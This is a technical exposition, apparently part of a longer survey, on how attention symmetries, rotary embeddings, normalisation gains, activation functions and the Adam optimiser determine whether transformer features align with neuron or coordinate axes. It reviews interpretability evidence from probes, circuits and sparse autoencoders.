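Let xᵢ be the residual-stream vector at position i. An attention head has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V map xᵢ to a much shorter query, key and value, and W_O maps a weighted sum of values back to a full-length vector. The head works in four steps.

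1. Compute qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and vⱼ = W_V xⱼ at every position.
2. Score each pair of positions as sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the width of the head (the number of coordinates in a query).
3. Apply softmax, which turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to 1: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).
4. Add W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ to the residual stream at position i.

Substituting the first step into the others gives a score of xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ/√d and an output of Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(W_O W_V)xⱼ. The four matrices affect the result only through the two products in brackets. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (Kuang, Amsel and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats the score as one function of two tokens, which the head applies to every pair.

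For any invertible d×d matrix S, replacing W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves the product W_QᵀW_K unchanged, because the two middle factors of W_QᵀSᵀ(S⁻¹)ᵀW_K cancel. Similarly, for any invertible matrix P, replacing W_V with PW_V and W_O with W_O P⁻¹ leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves both facts and counts the redundant parameters that result.

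For a head of width two, let S have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that (S⁻¹)ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Let P be the convolution example's rotation by about 53 degrees. One query attends to two tokens, A and B, and W_O writes to a single coordinate of the residual stream. The table leaves out the division by √d.

| | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Keys of A and B | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, −1), (0, 1) |
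| Scores | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Attention weights | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Values of A and B | (5, 0), (0, 5) | (3, 4), (−4, 3) |
| Weighted sum of values | (3.66, 1.34) | (1.12, 3.73) |
| Output weights | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Output | 6.34 | 6.34 |

The first value coordinate corresponds to token A alone in the original head and to a mix of both tokens in the changed head, but the two heads produce the same output. The attention operation therefore does not single out individual coordinates within a head.

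The matrix S is a shear, which also changes lengths and angles. The two keys were perpendicular before the shear and are 135 degrees apart after it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that the angle between two keys is a property of one particular set of weights, not of the function the model computes. They apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys with a high cosine similarity to others, so two models with identical outputs could discard different keys. They propose instead using the average squared change in score when one key replaces the other, a quantity that no change of basis affects. In the example, replacing one key with the other changes the query's score by 1 both before and after the shear.

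Even the zero point of the keys is arbitrary. Adding a vector b to every key adds the same number, qᵢ·b, to all the scores for position i, and softmax cancels it. The sign of a key coordinate therefore means nothing by itself.

This freedom applies to the function that a given set of weights computes, and training may not necessarily preserve it. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found that when two models differ only by a rotation inside their heads, Adam makes them diverge, starting at the first training step, while gradient descent does not.

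### Several heads

A multi-head layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Most implementations join the heads' weighted sums into one vector and multiply it by one output matrix, which gives the same total. With 12 heads of width 64, for instance, this vector has 768 coordinates, and each belongs to one head.

A change of basis that mixes coordinates from different heads generally gives a different result before attention than after it, because each head has its own attention weights. If head 1 attends only to token A and head 2 only to token B, rotating their outputs across the two heads mixes information from both tokens in head 1's coordinates. Applying the same rotation before attention can't do this, because head 1 still receives information only from A.

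*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts the ways to reorder the eight coordinates of two heads of width four. Of the 40,320 reorderings, 39,168 mix the heads and can change the output. The other 1,152 reorder coordinates within a head or swap the two whole heads. In a numerical check, exchanging just one coordinate between heads changed the layer's output.

There are normally no other symmetries. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves this for layers whose matrices have full rank and whose heads all have different products W_QᵀW_K. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and changing the basis inside each head turns one layer into the other.

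Two heads are distinct only if their products differ. If the products were the same, the heads would have the same attention weights for every text, and any invertible mixing of their value coordinates would give the same result whether applied before or after those weights. Two heads of width 64 would then behave as one head of width 128. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the reverse step, splitting one head into two that share its attention weights and divide its output between them. Similarly, the channels of a depthwise convolution are distinct only if their filters differ.

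The narrower the heads, the closer each block comes to being an axis. If every head had width one, the only change of basis left inside a head would be a rescaling, and each coordinate of the joined vector would be its own axis. Morrow's count shows the same trend. When H heads share a fixed total width, 1/(2H) of the layer's parameters are redundant, which is half for a single head and about 4% for 12. But heads of width 64 are still far from single axes, because each allows any invertible 64×64 change of basis for its values.

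A drawback of narrow heads is that a head of width d can compare two tokens along at most d directions of the residual stream. Kuang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with eight heads to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. The models failed unless the width of each head was nearly as large as the number of input dimensions.

The architecture therefore allows features to be sorted into blocks without lying on axes. For example, one head might carry everything about the language of a text, while "French" is a direction spread over all 64 of its value coordinates. The blocks also don't coincide with coordinates of the residual stream, because each head's output matrix writes to a subspace whose orientation is learned. This subspace has at most d dimensions and can overlap with those of other heads.

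### Shared keys and values

Many current language models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. In the models of *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), six query heads share two key-value heads, so each key-value head serves a group of three query heads. Changing the basis of the shared keys therefore requires the same compensating change in all three query heads. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves that this reduces the freedom from one rotation per query head to one per group. The values lose freedom in the same way.

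Sharing keys within a group of heads doesn't make any coordinate special, because rotating the shared keys and all the group's queries together leaves the attention scores unchanged. But it does make coordinates comparable across those heads. Each head's fifth query coordinate multiplies the same key coordinate, whereas the fifth coordinates of heads with separate keys are unrelated.

### Rotary position embeddings

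The score does not depend on the order of the tokens unless the model encodes their positions. Early transformers did this by adding a position vector to each token's input vector. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that this does not change the heads' symmetries, because it only shifts the vectors the heads receive.

Most recent language models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which do reduce the symmetries. RoPE groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs, each with a fixed frequency φ. At position i, it rotates each pair by an angle of iφ before the head computes the scores. The query and key rotations partly cancel in the score, leaving qᵢᵀR(j − i)kⱼ, where R(j − i) rotates each pair by (j − i)φ.

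The rotation matrix R now stands between the query and the key, so after the change of basis by S, the score contains SᵀR(S⁻¹)ᵀ. This equals R for every distance only if Sᵀ commutes with all the rotations R. Yao and colleagues show that if all frequencies differ, S can rotate and scale each pair of coordinates independently but cannot mix pairs. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, these changes and the reordering of heads are the only ones still allowed for queries and keys.

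With RoPE, an attention score can depend on which pair of coordinates holds a feature. Suppose a head has two pairs, and RoPE rotates the first by 90 degrees per position and the second hardly at all. If a query and a key both equal (1, 0, 0, 0), their score is 1 at distance zero and 0 at distance one. Exchanging the pairs in both vectors gives (0, 0, 1, 0), and the score is then about 1 at both distances. Without RoPE, the exchange would not change the score.

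In a head of width 128, the freedom for queries and keys falls from 16,384 parameters to 128, one angle and one stretch for each of 64 pairs. The freedom to rotate falls from 8,128 angles to 64. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates models to make their activations easier to store at low precision, does not use these 64 angles because they are too few to suppress outliers.

Unlike convolution, RoPE assigns frequencies to particular coordinates. With a common choice of frequencies and a width of 128, the fastest pair of coordinates completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. A match that has to hold across thousands of tokens therefore needs slow pairs, because the fastest pair's contribution changes sign about every 3 tokens. This is a reason for some features of queries and keys to occupy particular planes, although neither coordinate within a plane is special.

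Pairs with equal frequencies can mix with each other, so the axes that RoPE singles out depend on the details of the design. Some models in *Does the Mixer Matter?* apply RoPE to only 64 of the 128 coordinates in each head. The other 64 have a frequency of zero, so RoPE allows any invertible change of basis among them. The same models pair each rotated coordinate with the one 32 positions away, half the rotated width, so the planes need not consist of neighbouring coordinates.

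RoPE has no effect on the freedom of values and outputs, because it inserts nothing between W_V and W_O.

### Normalised queries and keys

Many models also normalise each query and key to keep the scores from growing too large. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual form, in which coordinate c of a query becomes

γ_c · q_c / √(mean of the squared coordinates),

with a learned gain γ_c for each coordinate (and a tiny constant under the root). Keys have gains of their own.

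Dividing by the root mean square rules out shears, since the divisor depends on the length of the query, but a rotation keeps lengths and so passes through. The gains are what can single out the axes. Leaving out RoPE for the moment, the score is a constant times Σ_c g_c q_c k_c, where g_c is the product of the query gain and the key gain. If all the g_c are equal, this is an ordinary dot product, and rotating queries and keys together changes nothing. If a head of width two has g = (4, 1), the score is 4q₁k₁ + q₂k₂. After the 53-degree rotation, the same score requires

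2.08q₁k₁ + 1.44q₁k₂ + 1.44q₂k₁ + 2.92q₂k₂,

and no choice of gains produces the two cross terms. Rotating queries and keys by different amounts doesn't help either. When the g_c are all non-zero and differ in size, only reorderings and sign changes remain, as for tanh.

RoPE already fixes the coordinate pairs but still allows a rotation within each pair. Equal gains within a pair preserve that freedom, whereas unequal gains remove it, so RoPE and the gains together can single out every query and key coordinate.

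How strongly the axes stand out depends on how unequal the normalisation gains become in training. In the models of *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), all gains start at 2.0, so the normalisation initially favours no axis. During training the average gain falls while the largest roughly doubles. The paper also points out that raising the gain on selected coordinates helps only if they consistently carry the signal that matches queries to keys. This suggests that training uses the axes, though a gain's size does not show what its coordinate represents.

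Commonly, all heads in a layer share one set of gains, so the coordinates of one head cannot be reordered unless those of the others are too. *SwiftQK* (2026) describes another version, which normalizes the queries of all heads together with a single divisor. A rotation inside a head leaves this divisor unchanged as well, so the per-coordinate gains remain the only obstacle to such a rotation.

Neither version affects the values. However, some recent models multiply each head's output by a learned gate before W_O. Any change of basis for the value coordinates is still possible if the gate has one factor per head, but only reordering and rescaling are possible if it has a separate factor for each coordinate.

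### The residual stream

The matrices around the residual stream can absorb a rotation, but the normalisation step before each layer needs separate analysis. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate the whole stream by any Q without changing the model's output.

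1. Multiply the columns of each matrix that reads from the stream by the gains in front of it, and set those gains to 1.
2. Rotate the token embeddings, so that the stream starts as Qx instead of x.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the right. The division keeps the rotation intact, because Qx has the same length as x, and Qᵀ then reverses it.
4. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the left. Each layer now adds Qz where it used to add z, and the sum is Q(x + z).
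5. Let the final matrix, which predicts the next token, also reverse the rotation.

Normalisation gains single out axes inside a head but not in the residual stream. The stream's gains are followed directly by a matrix that can absorb them, whereas the gains on queries and keys go straight into a dot product. The position of the normalisation matters for the same reason. If a model normalises a layer's output just before adding it to the stream, there is no matrix between the gains and the stream, so unequal gains single out the stream's coordinates.

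Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this singles out the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). That direction favours no neuron axis, since it makes the same angle with all of them, with a cosine of only 0.028 in a stream with 1,280 coordinates. LayerNorm still commutes with any rotation that leaves the all-ones direction in place, and such rotations can mix the remaining 1,279 dimensions freely.

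Ashkboos and colleagues remove even this exception. LayerNorm deletes the all-ones component before any layer can read it, so the layers don't need to write it to the stream. They build the mean subtraction into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream, which gives an equivalent network with RMSNorm.

They then use this freedom to compress models, rotating the stream so that its axes follow the directions in which the activations vary most and deleting the coordinates that vary least. Each block gets its own rotation, with a small extra matrix on the connection that bypasses the block. Removing up to 25% of the parameters this way kept 99% of the accuracy of the Llama 2 and OPT models with about 70 billion parameters, and 90% for the much smaller Phi-2. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same theorem to spread out extreme activation values, so that a model can run with four-bit numbers.

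Elhage and colleagues tested the symmetry on a 200-million-parameter model trained with a version of RMSNorm that uses a single gain for all coordinates. Randomly rotating the trained model raised its test loss, about 3.02, by much less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds. Yet the model's stored coordinates had outliers at least as extreme as those of a model with LayerNorm. The outliers therefore don't require LayerNorm's mean subtraction or separate gains, and a model whose operations favour no axis can still end up with unusual coordinates.

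### Softmax selects tokens

Softmax is the nonlinear step of attention, and it singles out token positions as axes. It exponentiates each token's score separately, so reordering the tokens only reorders the attention weights, but rotating the vector of scores would change the result in a way no later matrix could undo.

Exponentiation also lets a head pick a few tokens out of a long text. If the other T − 1 tokens have equal scores, one token receives 90% of the attention when its score exceeds theirs by ln(9(T − 1)), which is 9.1 for a thousand tokens and 16.0 for a million. The difference in scores, and with it the size of the learned weights, needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

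Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, turn this into a statement about learning. They limit the size of a head's weight matrices and ask how many different functions it can then compute, counting two functions as the same if their outputs differ by less than ε on all m training sequences. The logarithm of this number, N, satisfies

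log N ≤ C · log(mT)/ε²,

where T is the context length and C depends on the dimensions and norms of the matrices but not on T. (The bound leaves out logarithmic factors in other quantities.) The number of examples that suffices for learning grows in proportion to log N, so a context a thousand times longer requires only moderately more examples.

The proof uses the fact that changing every score by at most δ changes the attention weights by at most 2δ in total, however many tokens there are. The effect of score errors on the output therefore depends on the largest error, not on a sum over T positions. Similar bounds hold for several heads and for deep networks, although C can grow exponentially with depth. If the model also has to learn a separate vector for each position, the dependence on T can become linear.

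Edelman and colleagues also show that heads with small weights can represent useful functions of a few positions. Given a string of T bits, attention alone can approximate functions such as "all of these s bits are 1", with query weights that grow like log(Ts). Attention followed by a feedforward network can compute any function of the s bits exactly, though the weights may then grow like 2ˢ. They call this ability to select a few positions with small weights and then compute flexible functions of them "sparse variable creation".

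They tested the prediction by training transformers on random bit strings, with a label that was 1 only if three hidden bits were all 1. A string of length T = 400 has about 10.6 million possible triples, so any method needs at least 24 yes-or-no labels to identify the right one. In the runs they show, the transformer overfitted with 100 examples and learned the rule with 200. The number of examples it needed grew more slowly than T, which agrees with the theory but doesn't establish that the growth is logarithmic.

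Edelman and colleagues show that attention favours functions that depend on a few positions, in the sense that it can learn them from few examples even as the context grows. The result doesn't imply that trained heads must attend to few tokens, because a head whose query and key matrices are zero satisfies any limit on the norms and gives every token the same weight.

This is sparsity over positions, which is independent of sparsity over neurons. As in the two-token example, changing the basis of a head's values doesn't change its attention weights. A head can therefore attend to only three of 400 tokens and still spread the information from them over all of its value coordinates.

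## What trained transformers show

The algebra makes it plausible that features align with individual neurons in a transformer's feedforward layers, but not with the coordinates of a head's value vectors. For queries and keys, alignment is plausible only where rotary embeddings or normalisation gains act on them. Training might also separate features by head. Researchers have looked for features in all of these places, but some of their tests are much stronger than others.

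### Probing feedforward neurons

A feedforward layer multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix that lengthens it, often about fourfold. It then applies an elementwise function such as GELU, and a second matrix shortens the result to the original length. The layer's neurons are the coordinates of the longer vector. Gurnee and colleagues applied their sparse probes to these neurons in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for more than 100 features, such as the language of a text, the tense of a verb and a person's occupation.

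The single neurons that tracked a feature most clearly were mostly in the middle layers, and they tracked the kind of text. One responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, and others responded to French. When the researchers fixed one French neuron at zero in the smallest model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other text hardly changed. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with 12,000 in the smallest, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Other neurons there probably carry much of the same information, so a neuron can track a feature closely even when other neurons also carry it.

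In early layers, the probes found neurons for each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", that distinguished the compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its two words. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination observed, because other phrases rarely activate all three. The feature's direction therefore has a few large entries among thousands, which puts it between perfect alignment with a coordinate axis and a random orientation.

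A feature that needs several neurons is not always in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female footballers. A model could represent "living", "female" and "footballer" with one neuron each. A probe for the combination would then fail with one neuron and succeed with three, even though all three features are perfectly aligned. A probe's score can also overstate how specific a neuron is. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 at detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles caused less than half of its activations. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score.

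### Circuits made of neurons

A probe shows that a neuron carries information, but not how many neurons a behaviour depends on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The task was to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", along with three harder sentence patterns in which other words separate or surround the subject and the verb. They ranked the model's units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top-ranked units, and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. The measure of success was

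faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the strength of the preference for the correct verb form in the full model M, in the model with only the chosen units C intact, and in the model with no units intact (∅). If these preferences are 5, 4.6 and 1, the faithfulness is 0.9. A good circuit also has to destroy the preference when the researchers remove it and leave everything else in place.

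Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neuron activations with circuits made of the coordinates of the feedforward layers' outputs, and found that the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. The output is a linear function of the activations, so it contains no information that the activations lack, and it has fewer coordinates, 4,096 per layer against 14,336 neurons. They attribute the contrast to the elementwise function, which acts on the neurons and not on the output coordinates. They found a similar factor in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. This is some of the best evidence that trained transformers use their neuron axes, though the matrix that maps activations to outputs changes the width of the vector as well as its axes. A random rotation of the activations would be a cleaner control, because it would change only the axes.

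They also compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Many researchers use these directions in place of neurons because they assume superposition makes neurons unsuitable. With a standard method of ranking units, the autoencoder circuits were still somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits. The gap closed when they used RelP, a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers while estimating each unit's effect. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron separately at each word of the sentence, then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage therefore came from how they were chosen.

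A second task asked for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into groups for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of the 50 such questions tested, changing the strength of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

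However, small circuits do not require neurons with a single meaning. In one of the verb patterns, the top-ranked neuron at the subject responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, to what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Sentences built from a few English templates will rarely activate a neuron through its other meanings, so a polysemantic neuron can work as well as a monosemantic one on a narrow task.

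### Neurons compared with learned features

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison on standard tests. The table gives results from two of these tests for a middle layer of each model. "Probing" measures how well a few units predict labelled properties of a text. For "explanation", a language model describes a unit after seeing texts that activate it, then uses that description to predict where the unit will activate in new texts.

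| | All neurons | Only the ten most active | Sparse autoencoder | Untrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, probing | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probing | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| Gemma 2 2B, explanation | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanation | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Neurons score close to the autoencoders, but on probing so does a layer with random weights, so the probing scores are little evidence of what training does to the axes. The explanation test separates them better. Neurons score nearly as well as the autoencoders when the test counts only the ten largest activations at each position, which suggests that the neurons' weak activations are the hardest to explain.

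One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind without knowing their origin, and found a recognisable pattern in 14 neurons and 15 autoencoder features. One judge and so few units are not enough to rank the two methods, but most units of both kinds were hard to interpret on a quick inspection. In vision transformers, however, neurons did worse than autoencoder features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that two groups of raters, who did not know which units were which, found the autoencoder features clearly more interpretable than raw neurons in every layer.

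Methods with similar scores can still find different features. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons of one layer with the features of a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce a whole feedforward layer's output from its input. Only 5.7% of the neurons wrote to the residual stream in nearly the same direction as some transcoder feature (a cosine above 0.9), and 41% had no counterpart with a cosine above 0.3. The transcoder may have separated features that the neurons mix, or it may have learned features that the model does not use, and Ye and colleagues do not rule out either explanation.

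None of these comparisons can settle whether features tend to align with the neuron axes, because they compare neurons only with directions that a method has searched for. De Varda and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions.

### Query, key and value coordinates

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared attention coordinates with feedforward neurons by generating images. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to increase the value of one coordinate or neuron, summed over all image patches, while suppressing meaningless fine detail. In ViT-B/16, the images for feedforward neurons, measured after GELU, showed recognisable textures, parts and objects. The method also worked for feedforward neurons in dozens of other vision transformers. The images for query, key and value coordinates showed noisy high-frequency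 patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers.

This matches the prediction from the symmetries. Ghiasi and colleagues instead suggest that too many concepts share too few coordinates in the queries, keys and values, which have 768 coordinates each, compared with 3,072 neurons in the feedforward layer. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of width from that of the activation function, because both change together.

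The two explanations also depend on each other. Before GELU, all 3,072 values are linear functions of the same 768 numbers, so widening the layer adds axes but no dimensions. The extra axes can represent features cleanly only if something removes the interference between the features, as ReLU did in the code for fur, grass and water. Rotating the 3,072 activations at random before generating the images would help distinguish the explanations. If width alone made the neurons clear, the rotated directions should look about as clear as the originals. Ye and colleagues found that language models with wider feedforward layers did not consistently score better, which is weak evidence that width is not the whole explanation.

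In language models with rotary embeddings, which rotate fixed pairs of coordinates at different speeds, queries and keys clearly favor some coordinates over others. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) reports that in every such model tested, a few query and key coordinates hold far larger numbers than the rest, and these coordinates are concentrated among the slowly rotating pairs. Value vectors, which are not rotated, show no regular pattern. GPT-Neo and OPT-2.7B, which do not use rotary embeddings, lack the concentration, while GPT-NeoX, which uses them, has it. These models differ in other ways too, but the contrast between keys and value vectors occurs within a single model, so it is harder to explain by anything other than rotary embeddings.

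A coordinate can have a large value without carrying information about the text. The slowest pair in the earlier example takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn. If a key had the same large value there for every token, and the query pointed the same way, its contribution to the score would change by less than 1% over a distance of 1,000 tokens, and softmax would cancel almost all of it. *Massive Values* argues that the large coordinates mainly carry the meaning of the text and not its order, so they would have to vary from token to token. Slow pairs suit that role because their rotation changes the score so little with distance. In models that rotate only part of each query and key, the unrotated coordinates also match content regardless of position, according to *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025).

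Rotary embeddings therefore appear to determine which pairs of coordinates carry certain information. This is a form of alignment with planes instead of single axes, and it comes from the position encoding, not from attention itself. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) argues that these embeddings may lead heads to make poor use of some dimensions when they retrieve information from far away.

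### What single heads do

If training sorts features into heads, removing a head should damage particular abilities. Early pruning studies found some heads like this and many that a model could do without. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) identified heads in translation models that attend to a neighbouring word, follow a grammatical relation, or pick out the rarest words in a sentence. They then trained an English–Russian model further with a penalty on the number of active heads. This removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and the model's BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by only 0.15. The specialised heads tended to be removed last. But because training continued during pruning, the remaining heads may have learned to do what the removed ones did.

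In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from trained models. Many heads could be removed without significantly affecting performance, and some layers worked with only one. This redundancy fits poorly with the idea that each head holds its own set of features.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues later trained autoencoders on the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). After examining every head in GPT-2 Small, they estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. They also studied induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Among several heads that seemed to duplicate each other, some respond to short repetitions and others need a longer match. Heads therefore do specialise,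 but in narrower functions than one per head would suggest, and few heads have only one role.

Arora and colleagues tested their ranking method on a benchmark that shows a similar pattern. Its units are whole heads and whole feedforward layers, and its score measures how far a partial model departs from the full one, with 0 being perfect. On Llama 3.1, the best methods that choose individual connections between units averaged 0.08, while methods that choose whole units averaged 0.41 or worse. A task apparently needs only some of the connections of each head it uses, which would leave the others free for different tasks.

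Features can also be spread over several heads. Suppose one head gives token A 70% of its attention and token B 30%, and another head does the reverse. If both heads read the same information from each token, call it a for token A and b for token B, their results are 0.7a + 0.3b and 0.3a + 0.7b. The output matrices can multiply the first by 1.75 and the second by −0.75, and the sum is a. The layer has then copied the information from token A alone, although both heads attended to both tokens. Removing either head would spoil the copy, so damage after pruning a head does not prove that the feature belonged to that head.

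Even a head with a single role would align features only with its block of coordinates.

### Random directions in BERT

Much of the evidence about single neurons depends on people looking at the inputs that activate them most. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions in image classifiers also seem interpretable when examined this way, and *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) reported the same for language. BERT, an early transformer, places a special token at the start of each text, and the researchers used the 768 coordinates of that token's vector in the final layer. A single coordinate could seem to encode one simple concept, and so could a linear combination of coordinates, which is a direction off the axes.

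These readings were misleading, because the activations encoded something far more complex. The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection. A direction that responds to a complicated mixture of properties can look simple in a collection that contains only one part of the mixture.

These coordinates belong to the residual stream, where no elementwise function acts, so they are arguably not neurons in the relevant sense. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction between the residual stream and feedforward neurons in *Softmax Linear Units*. Gurnee and colleagues also see no reason to expect alignment in the residual stream, apart from quirks of the optimiser. If that is right, coordinates and random directions there should look equally meaningful, and the BERT result leaves open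 whether feedforward neurons would be more meaningful than random directions.

BERT normalises the residual stream itself after each layer, so unequal gains can single out its coordinates. But the test could have missed a preference for those coordinates, just as looking at top images failed to reveal the alignment of channels in convolutional networks. The BERT result is therefore compatible with either no alignment or moderate alignment.

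The warning about top examples also applies to feedforward neurons. In the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, one early neuron responds to "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases. Over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who saw only those 20 examples would have taken it for a specialised detector.

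### Changing the activation function

The strongest reason to credit the feedforward nonlinearity comes from an experiment that replaced it. Elhage and colleagues trained language models in which GELU gave way to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where each coordinate is multiplied by its own share of the softmax. The function favours activation vectors that lie on an axis. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length, but SoLU shortens the first from 2 to about 1.4 and the second from 2 to 0.5.

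The models had between 1 and 64 layers. For each size, the researchers inspected 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to about 60% in the SoLU models, but with 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%. The attention layers had the same design in both versions, so the change in the feedforward layers must have caused the difference.

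How much alignment this added is uncertain. SoLU alone made the models perform as if they were 30 to 50% smaller, and the researchers restored performance by adding a normalisation step after it. That step can enlarge the small activations that SoLU leaves behind, so features spread over many neurons may have survived in activations the raters did not examine. A model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two versions, so normalisation accounts for part of the gain. Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

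There is no comparable evidence that attention aligns features with coordinate axes. If attention did this on its own, the alignment would have to appear in the value coordinates, but neither the generated images nor the sizes of activations show any there. Preferred query and key coordinates appear in models with rotary embeddings. Features are only loosely sorted into heads, which are blocks of coordinates, not single axes. Features also partly align with channels in convolutional networks, which have no attention layers. The activation function is therefore a better explanation than attention for why features in transformers align with neuron axes.

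The residual stream also has unusual coordinates, even though no elementwise function acts on it, so elementwise functions cannot be the whole explanation. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute these coordinates to the Adam optimiser. Constraints on the weights can also matter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training forces most weights to zero, and the parts of the model that perform simple tasks often contain both neurons and residual-stream coordinates that match natural concepts.

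Attention could still strengthen alignment indirectly, by changing which features the feedforward layers receive. One could test this by training two models with the same feedforward layers, optimiser and data, one with attention and the other with a different way of mixing positions, and comparing how much each model's performance drops when its neuron activations are rotated.

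## The optimiser: how Adam ties features to the stored coordinates

Any such comparison has to keep the optimiser fixed, because Adam, the usual choice for transformers, gives the stored coordinates a special role even where the architecture does not. The clearest case is the residual stream, where a few coordinates hold far larger values than the others even though the surrounding matrices could absorb any rotation.

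Elhage and colleagues ran 131,072 tokens of text through their 200-million-parameter model and counted the coordinates whose absolute value exceeded 6 at least once. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 of these outliers, and the number grew from earlier to later layers.

### How Adam depends on the coordinates

The gradient G lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent changes the weights by −ηG, where η is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, which Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write as

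M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G,
V ← β₂V + (1 − β₂)G²,

where G² squares each entry separately. Adam corrects both averages for having started at zero and then changes the weights by −ηM/(√V + ε), with a tiny constant ε. Dividing by √V gives all weights steps of similar size, even those whose gradients are usually small.

On the first step, M equals G and √V equals |G|, so each weight moves by almost exactly η and only the sign of its gradient matters. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Leaving out the minus sign, gradient descent moves along (3, 1) and Adam along (1, 1). Now rotate the weights by 45 degrees, as in the fur-and-grass example. The gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The two networks computed the same function before the step, and gradient descent moves both in the same direction in the original coordinates,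 but Adam moves them in different directions.

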